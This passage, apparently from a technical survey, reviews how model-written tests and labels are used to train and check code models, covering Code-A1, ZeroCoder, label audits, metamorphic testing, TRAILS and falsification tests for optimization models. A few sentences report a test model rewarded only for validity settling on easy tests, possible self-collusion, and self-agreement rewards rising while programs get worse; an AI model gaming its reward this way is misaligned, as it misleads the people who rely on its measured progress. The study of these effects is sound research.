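Code-A1 beat training on the existing tests, but by at most one percentage point. Its test model can find inputs that those tests miss. For example, one early program for finding three numbers with a given sum passed all the existing tests but listed the same triplet more than once. The trained test model exposed this bug with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which is small enough to label at a glance.

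Even after training, nearly two-thirds of the 7B model's test cases were wrong on a benchmark of real-world functions. The code model could still learn from the tests because the reference solution corrected their labels. When the researchers had the 1.5B test model write only inputs, the code model's average hardly changed (56.6% compared with 57.0%), although label accuracy on sets of five tests fell from 27.1% to 11.2%. The programs improved because of the choice of inputs, and writing labels mostly preserved the test model's ability to label.

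The results confirm that a test model rewarded only for validity settles on easy tests. The code model's rewards then rose without a matching gain in ability. Rewarding only difficulty made training unstable. The results don't show how serious self-collusion is, because the self-play baseline never lets a model see its own program.

### How much the quality of the tests matters

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems with the same settings, changing only the tests. One set of tests came from TACO, an older collection, and the other came from their own pipeline, which uses human-written solutions to label the tests. In a check on programs written by another small model, about 61% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 79% for the new tests. TACO's tests also rejected 21% of the correct programs, while the new tests rejected 8%.

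| Qwen3-4B on 105 problems | Single attempt right | At least one of ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the better tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The weaker tests slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy, and the better ones raised it by about a point. The gain is clearer in the last column, where the two training runs differ by eight problems. These results come from one run per set of tests on a small benchmark, but their direction agrees with ZeroCoder's baselines, where weak tests also did more harm than good.

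He and colleagues also tried writing tests without a trusted solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a brute-force solver that labelled ten small, tricky inputs. The model also added one unlabelled input of maximum size, which a program passed if it finished in time. On 165 contest problems, 17.7% of the wrong programs passed these tests, compared with 32.5% for tests that the model had written directly and another model had filtered. Fewer than 3% of the correct programs failed either set. The researchers did not train a model on these tests, but brute-force labels look like a promising source of rewards.

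### When a model can learn from its own checks

A model can improve by training on its own output only if its checks make that output better than average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

If three of ten coin programs are correct, a test of the amount 6 with the label 2 keeps only those three, and the gap is +70 percentage points. With the label 3, the test keeps only the greedy programs, and the gap is −30 points. A test of the amount 5 keeps all ten programs, so the gap is zero. Training on the kept answers should then raise accuracy by about the gap, minus any loss from the model imitating them imperfectly.

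The researchers prompted models to judge their own answers without running any tests. The smallest models solved some arithmetic problems, but almost no judging method gave them a positive gap. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model in the main comparison, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking a grid is much easier than filling it, only the largest models benefited. Qwen2 72B had a gap of 17 points, while the 7B version had none. Even when a task is easier to check than to solve, a given model may not be able to check it. With code, running the programs helps, but the gap still depends on the labels.

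When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on arithmetic problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell. The models had probably stopped producing some rare, valid answers that their own checks failed to mark as correct.

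### Does the improvement last?

Researchers have run longer experiments with a simpler reward, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the model's most common answer. This can work at first because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls a positive generation–verification gap. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training with this reward initially performed as well as training on true answers, but performance later collapsed in every setting tested.

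*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the collapse to wrong labels. Label accuracy kept falling before performance dropped sharply, and training became stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels, which they could identify only because they had the true answers. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the collapse gets worse with more training problems, so a larger dataset may not fix it.

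ZeroCoder's reward is better grounded, because programs have to run and tests have to catch mutants. It may keep working over longer training, but 150 steps on fewer than 1,400 problems are not enough to tell. Fan and colleagues already found one warning sign when they tracked the share of selected programs that failed the official tests on 300 training problems. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose during training. CURE's training ran for longer, but it used true tests throughout.

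Training without true labels has worked over a short run, as measured by true tests on benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it works over many rounds. The true tests also showed which selector worked and whether the model was still improving. A model's reward for agreeing with itself can keep rising while its programs get worse, so anyone who trains this way needs at least a small set of trusted tests to know when to stop.

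## Auditing the labels and checking programs without them

Comparing a model's labels with trusted ones also shows how accurate the model's labels are on the problems where someone plans to use them. Published figures are a poor substitute because label accuracy varies so much with the model, the problem and the input size.

### Measuring accuracy at each size

An audit could run as follows:

1. Choose a measure of size, such as the length of a list, and group the inputs by it.
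2. Draw inputs at random within each group, from the same source that will supply the real tests.
3. Have the model label them with the same prompt and the same voting that it will use later.
4. Work out the right output for each input without looking at the model's label, then count the wrong labels.
5. Plot accuracy against size, and set the largest size at which the labels are accurate enough to use.

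A person can check the labels on small inputs by hand. For larger inputs, a constraint solver or a program with a good track record is faster. A brute-force solver also works, but if the same model wrote it, somebody should first check that it follows the right rule. Small models can be less accurate on inputs chosen to break a program, so an audit of ordinary inputs might overstate the labels' accuracy.

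A short calculation gives the number of labels to grade. If a share p of all labels is wrong, a random sample of n labels contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 60, this is 4.6%. So if 60 random labels are all right, one can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the labels at that size are wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 labels without an error.

The limit is approximately 3/n. Drug researchers use this formula for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The formula assumes that the grader catches every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same issue for drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless somebody looked for them thoroughly.

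Requiring zero errors is strict, since a model whose labels are 98% accurate would pass a 60-label audit only 30% of the time. Allowing one error while keeping the 5% limit takes 93 labels, and allowing two takes 124. The auditor has to choose the number of labels in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the limit too low.

Here is an invented audit of labels for shortest-route problems, with 60 labels at each size and a highest acceptable error rate of 10%.

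| Stops on the route | Wrong labels | Measured accuracy | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 93.3% | 14.6% |

The auditor would use labels for up to five stops. At six stops the measured accuracy is still above 90%, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate above 10%.

Because the audit works upwards through the sizes and stops at the first failure, it can accept sizes that are too inaccurate only if it accepts the smallest of them. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many sizes there are.

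The acceptable error rate depends on how the labels are used. The repair loop whose first drafts were 95% correct required label accuracy of about 98.4%. Confirming that accuracy would mean checking almost 190 labels at each size and finding no errors.

An audit takes a lot of grading, so it makes sense only if the same model will label tests for many problems. A programmer with one problem and six small tests should check all six.

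### Which labels to grade

Grading only the labels that disagree with the program, and counting the rest as right, saves work but misses every shared error, because a label that repeats the program's mistake agrees with the program. In the earlier example with shared errors, 10% of all labels were wrong, and 7.2% of all labels were wrong in the same way as the program. This audit would find only the remaining 2.8%, understating the error rate by more than a factor of three.

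The labels that agree with the program therefore need an outside grader too. If a filter has already discarded the others, the auditor should sample from the remaining labels, since they will determine which programs pass.

A second model is a weak substitute for an outside grader. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had models from two companies sort 100 tests by the kind of check each test made. The models agreed on 82% of the tests, but the researchers point out that this shows the labels are consistent, not that they are correct.

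The sample should also cover many problems. If a model misreads one problem, all ten of its labels for that problem may be wrong, so 60 labels from six problems give a less reliable estimate of its general accuracy than 60 labels from 60 problems.

### Checking an answer against the rules

Some checks need no label. A solution to a puzzle such as sudoku is correct if it obeys the rules, so a checker like those for problems with several correct outputs can replace the label completely. This doesn't work when a program reports that a puzzle has no solution, because there is then no answer to check.

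This check is not enough for the coin problem. For the amount 6, the greedy program returns 4 + 1 + 1, which uses valid coins and has the right sum. This proves that three coins are sufficient, but not that three is the smallest number.

A lower bound can sometimes prove that an answer is optimal. No coin is worth more than 4, so 1,500 coins make at most 6,000, and 6,002 needs at least 1,501. If the repaired program returns 1,501 valid coins that add up to 6,002, its answer must be optimal, although nobody could have labelled that input by hand. With these coins, the bound equals the right answer for every amount except 2. Few hard problems have such a convenient bound, and proving that an answer is the best can be as difficult as finding it.

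### Relations between outputs

A tester can also run the program on two related inputs and compare the results. Adding a new type of coin can never raise the minimum number of coins, because every earlier way of making the amount is still available. With coins of 1 and 3, the greedy program makes 6 with two coins, 3 + 3. With a coin of 4 added, it uses three, 4 + 1 + 1. At least one of those outputs must be wrong, and the tester can tell without working out either answer.

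Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998. It is attractive because one relation can check potentially millions of generated inputs, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains. However, a violation does not show which output is wrong, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it may need further analysis.

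A relation can also miss faults. For the amount 10, the greedy program returns four coins both with and without the coin of 4, so the comparison doesn't expose the error, although the right answer with all three denominations is three coins. A better relation for this program is that the minimum for a sum of two amounts is never larger than the sum of their minimums. The greedy program breaks this relation by returning 1 for the amount 3 and 2 for the amount 7, but 4 for the amount 10. It also breaks the relation at 6, 14, 18 and every other amount where the greedy method fails.

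This relation and the rule checker are together enough to prove a program's answers correct. If a program returns one coin for the amounts 1, 3 and 4, and satisfies the relation for every amount up to 100 and every single coin that can be split off from it, then by induction none of its answers up to 100 is too large. The checker confirms that the coins the program returns add up to the amount, so none of the answers is too small either, and all hundred are correct.

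But someone has to supply the relation, and a model can get it wrong. For example, a model might plausibly propose that a larger amount never needs fewer coins. This is false if there are coins worth 1 and 3 but not 2, because 2 then needs two coins and 3 needs only one. A test based on this relation would reject a correct program.

Naziri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 5 write 2,352 property-based tests, which check a general statement about a program on many generated inputs. The ten programs under test included the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. About 41% of the tests compared an output with that of another run or another implementation. For example, according to a scheduling program's manual, two ways of writing "weekly" mean the same thing, so both should produce the same schedule.

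The tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined 30 at random and judged that only nine exposed a real fault. The others included failures caused by wrong expectations, some about behaviour that the documentation leaves open. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of real faults is wide, from 17% to 48%.

With more careful screening, the same agent's tests found many real bugs. In a larger search, a model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining fault before reporting it. They reported 180 faults, of which maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, with 68 still undecided. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or hangs, and the rest were wrong results, which a tester can't recognise without some idea of what the program should do.

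### Judging an output instead of predicting it

A model can also look at what a program returned and judge whether it is right. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, built this into a method called TRAILS:

1. The model reads the specification and lists up to three scenarios that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each scenario, and a computer runs the program on them. If an input makes the program crash, the model tries to repair the input, and discards it if that fails.
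3. For each input, the model receives the specification, the input and the program's output, but not the code, and judges whether the output is correct.
4. TRAILS accepts the program if enough of the outputs pass, with 80% as the best threshold overall.

Hiding the code helps keep the model from following the program's logic. In one example, Alice and Bob play a game with coins, and the model has to decide whether a program names the right winner. The model accepted "Bob" for an input where Alice should win when it was given the code, but it detected the contradiction when it was given only the rules, the input and the output.

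The table compares TRAILS with asking the same model to read the code and give a verdict. The score is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models are medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, reading the code | LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | Harder contest problems, reading the code | Harder contest problems, TRAILS |
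|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral Small 24B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

TRAILS did better in every case, but its verdicts on the harder problems were still unreliable. It also used 12 to 22 times as many tokens. Tambon and Papadakis chose the threshold after seeing results on the same problems, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

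They argue that judging a concrete output is easier for a model than predicting one. This is plausible, since a model that can predict the output can also judge one by comparing it with its own prediction. Judging can also take less work. To reject "6 needs 3 coins", the model only has to find 3 + 3. To accept "6 needs 2 coins", it also has to rule out a single coin, which is the same work as predicting the answer. A model that treats the greedy method as always optimal will make the same mistake in both tasks, predicting 3 coins and accepting 3 as correct.

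Their experiments don't settle the question, because no condition had the model predict the outputs for the same inputs. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that inspecting a program's intermediate states did less harm than comparing its output with a self-generated label. Inspecting the states also had the model judge rather than predict, but it let the model see much more than the final output.

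TRAILS can miss a fault if none of its test inputs trigger it. One faulty function called itself endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second. TRAILS discarded all such inputs as invalid, so it tested the function only on inputs that worked and accepted it. Another program mishandled substrings that did not begin at the start of the text. Few runs produced an input that triggered this fault, but when one did, the model usually detected the error.

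### Tests that can prove a model wrong

In optimization, testers can derive relations from mathematics instead of guessing them. An optimization model describes a decision problem as a quantity to maximise or minimise within limits, and a solver finds the best plan. Language models increasingly write optimization models from plain-language descriptions, and researchers often check each one by comparing its best value with a label.

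Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, show that this comparison can reject a correct model and accept a faulty one. Their example is a factory that earns $120 on a gearbox housing and $90 on a bracket. A housing takes two machine-hours and a bracket takes one, and ten machine-hours are available. Each item also takes one inspection hour, and eight are available. The best plan is two housings and six brackets, for $780. A model that calculates in a currency worth a tenth of a dollar gives 7,800, so it fails the comparison even though its plan is right. If the profits are $140 and $60 instead, the best plan is five housings, for $700. A faulty model that omits the inspection limit gives the same answer and passes.

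In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) use relations instead of labels. Each number in a description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, which determines how the best value can change when that number changes.

| Change | What must follow if the model is right |
|---|---|
| Raise a capacity, such as a budget | The result gets no worse |
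| Set every requirement to zero when only costs count | The cost is exactly zero |
| Make one activity prohibitively expensive | The result is the same as without that activity |
| Swap all the data of two interchangeable products | The result stays the same |

Suppose raising a budget from 200 to 401 increases the lowest possible cost from 3,540 to 3,890. A correct model could not produce this result, because the old plan still fits the larger budget. Li and Hai prove that a model which uses every number in its stated role passes all the tests that apply to it, so a model that fails one must be faulty, though a model that passes them all may still be faulty.

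An existing method changes a capacity drastically and flags the model if the result moves by less than 5%. This wrongly flags any correct model with capacity to spare. Of 326 correct models, the existing method flagged 54.9%, while the new tests flagged none.

Li and Hai then planted single faults in the correct models. The table's middle column gives detection rates when the tests could use the declared structure of the correct formulation. The last column gives the rates when the tests could use only the suspect model and the stated roles, as would be the case in practice.

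| Planted fault | Detected with the correct structure | Detected in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| One limit points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| One limit is missing | 42.9% | 0% |
| One quantity is ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| The whole objective is doubled | 0% | 0% |
| A limit that never matters is added | 0% | 0% |

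The zeros follow from the theory. Doubling the objective leaves the best plan unchanged, so failing to detect it does no harm. An extra limit is undetectable if it affects none of the tested inputs, but it could matter on others. A unit error that multiplies one quantity by a constant passes every test that varies that quantity alone, and only swapping two interchangeable items can reliably expose it. The most worrying zero is the one for missing limits, because in real use the tests check only the limits that the model contains.

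The tests can also find faults that comparison with a correct label would miss. In 1,321 cases, the planted fault did not change the best value for the original numbers, so the faulty model would still have matched a correct label. The tests caught the fault in 40.4% of these cases.

The guarantee of no false alarms holds only if the roles are assigned correctly. A language model that reads "cost" as "capacity", for example, will apply the wrong theorem. In one experiment, a language model assigned the roles, and the tests flagged 155 of 562 candidate models that had given the right value. Li and Hai had a language model review every case, then had people check all the cases it considered real violations, all those it was unsure about, and a random sample of the rest. Only 3.2% of the flags correctly identified a fault, while 20.0% fell on models that were faulty for a different reason and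 76.8% came from misread roles.

An ordinary model judge caught many more faulty models than the tests did, but it also flagged some correct ones. On a panel of 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones, DeepSeek-V4-flash, using a vote over five verdicts, flagged 93.2% of the faulty models and 11.7% of the correct ones. The tests flagged 47.7% of the faulty models and none of the correct ones. Li and Hai suggest using both, treating the tests' flags as proof of a fault and the judge's flags as a reason for a person to check.

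### When sampled programs disagree

A similar proof works for ordinary programs and needs no knowledge of the problem. If two programs for the same task return different outputs on one input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measure called incoherence, the probability that two programs a model writes for the same task return different outputs on a random input.

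Let E be the probability that one such program is wrong on a random input. Two programs can disagree only if the first or the second is wrong, so

incoherence ≤ 2E.

Half the incoherence is therefore a lower limit on the error rate. If 70% of a model's coin programs are greedy and the rest are correct, two of them disagree on the amount 6 with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. At least 21% of the model's outputs for that amount must then be wrong, though the actual figure is 70%. If all the programs were greedy, incoherence would be zero and every output for the amount 6 would be wrong.

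The study tested 16 models on two sets of basic Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. If each input has only one right output, correct programs always agree, so they cannot raise a false alarm.

Tasks on which all the programs agreed give a direct measure of shared errors. On these tasks, the programs' outputs were wrong 19% of the time in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions or mistakes in the reference solutions. Even so, agreement among ten programs on a thousand inputs is not enough to conclude that they are right.

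Generating more programs, and more varied ones, helped more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, going from two programs to ten raised the detection rate from 40% to 72%, and fifty programs raised it to 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%. A higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, raised detection from 54% to 81%. A high temperature may be poor for writing a single program, but it makes the model's uncertainty easier to see.

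### What a few outside labels add

Very few trusted labels brought large benefits in the experiments with FCoReBench and ZeroCoder. ZeroCoder's ten labelled problems improved its tests as well as its programs. Fan and colleagues report that the 7B model's test writing improved on its starting level by 24.3% with these problems and by 15.6% without them.

A study at Amazon seems to suggest the opposite. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms in a warehouse by following a written procedure with 44 decision steps. For each step, a language model wrote a tool, a small program that queries the warehouse's data and returns "true", "false" or "no data". The researchers counted a tool as successful only if it was right on all of its held-out cases (up to 200 per tool).

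The tools succeeded 94.5% of the time with the full set of labelled cases for each step, 91.8% with five labelled cases per step, and 91.6% with none.

The difference of 0.2 points does not measure the value of five labels, because the two runs used different models and methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tools in the run with five labels. In the run without labels, GLM-4.7 wrote them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the evidence, and Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed the failures. The label-free run also needed a more elaborate procedure:

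1. Three agents each investigated one unlabelled case in the live data, and a judge discarded any investigation that did not follow the written procedure.
2. The model wrote ten candidate tools and ran them on the three cases.
3. A majority vote over the investigations and the tools' outputs supplied a provisional label for each case.
4. Over five rounds, the model revised the tools that disagreed with these labels or failed a code review by a judge, and the system repeated the vote.

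The vote mattered most, since the success rate fell by 8.6 points with one candidate instead of ten. Removing the revisions, the code review or two of the three investigated cases lowered it by between 2.1 and 3.4 points.

Several features of this task made labels less necessary. The written procedure stated the rule for each step, and most of the difficulty lay in details such as field names and missing values, many of which the live data could supply. With the written procedure alone, only 75.7% of GLM-4.7's tools succeeded, so the model did need outside information, though not labels. The verdicts were also simple. An agent had to find the right numbers and compare them with a threshold, which leaves less room for error than a long calculation.

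In the run with all the labels, four of the 44 steps caused almost all the errors. Three had unusual cases, such as a negative denominator, that neither the procedure nor the labelled examples covered. Adding labelled examples of these cases raised the success rate from 94.5% to 96.6%, and also rewriting the fourth step, which was ambiguous, raised it to 99.9%. With a clarified procedure and no labels, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 99.1%. A few labels are therefore most useful where the description omits a case or is ambiguous, but a clearer sentence in the description may help just as much.

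In the ambiguous step, correct labels made one tool worse. The first version averaged readings over five minutes, as the procedure required, but excluded a reading exactly at the start of that period and failed six cases. After two revisions, the tool failed fewer of the labelled cases but averaged over ten minutes, which did not follow the procedure.

The researchers still used 8,022 labelled cases for evaluation, produced by a program whose logic they had checked with experts. They could have built the same tools without these cases, but they could not have known that 91.6% of the tools worked.
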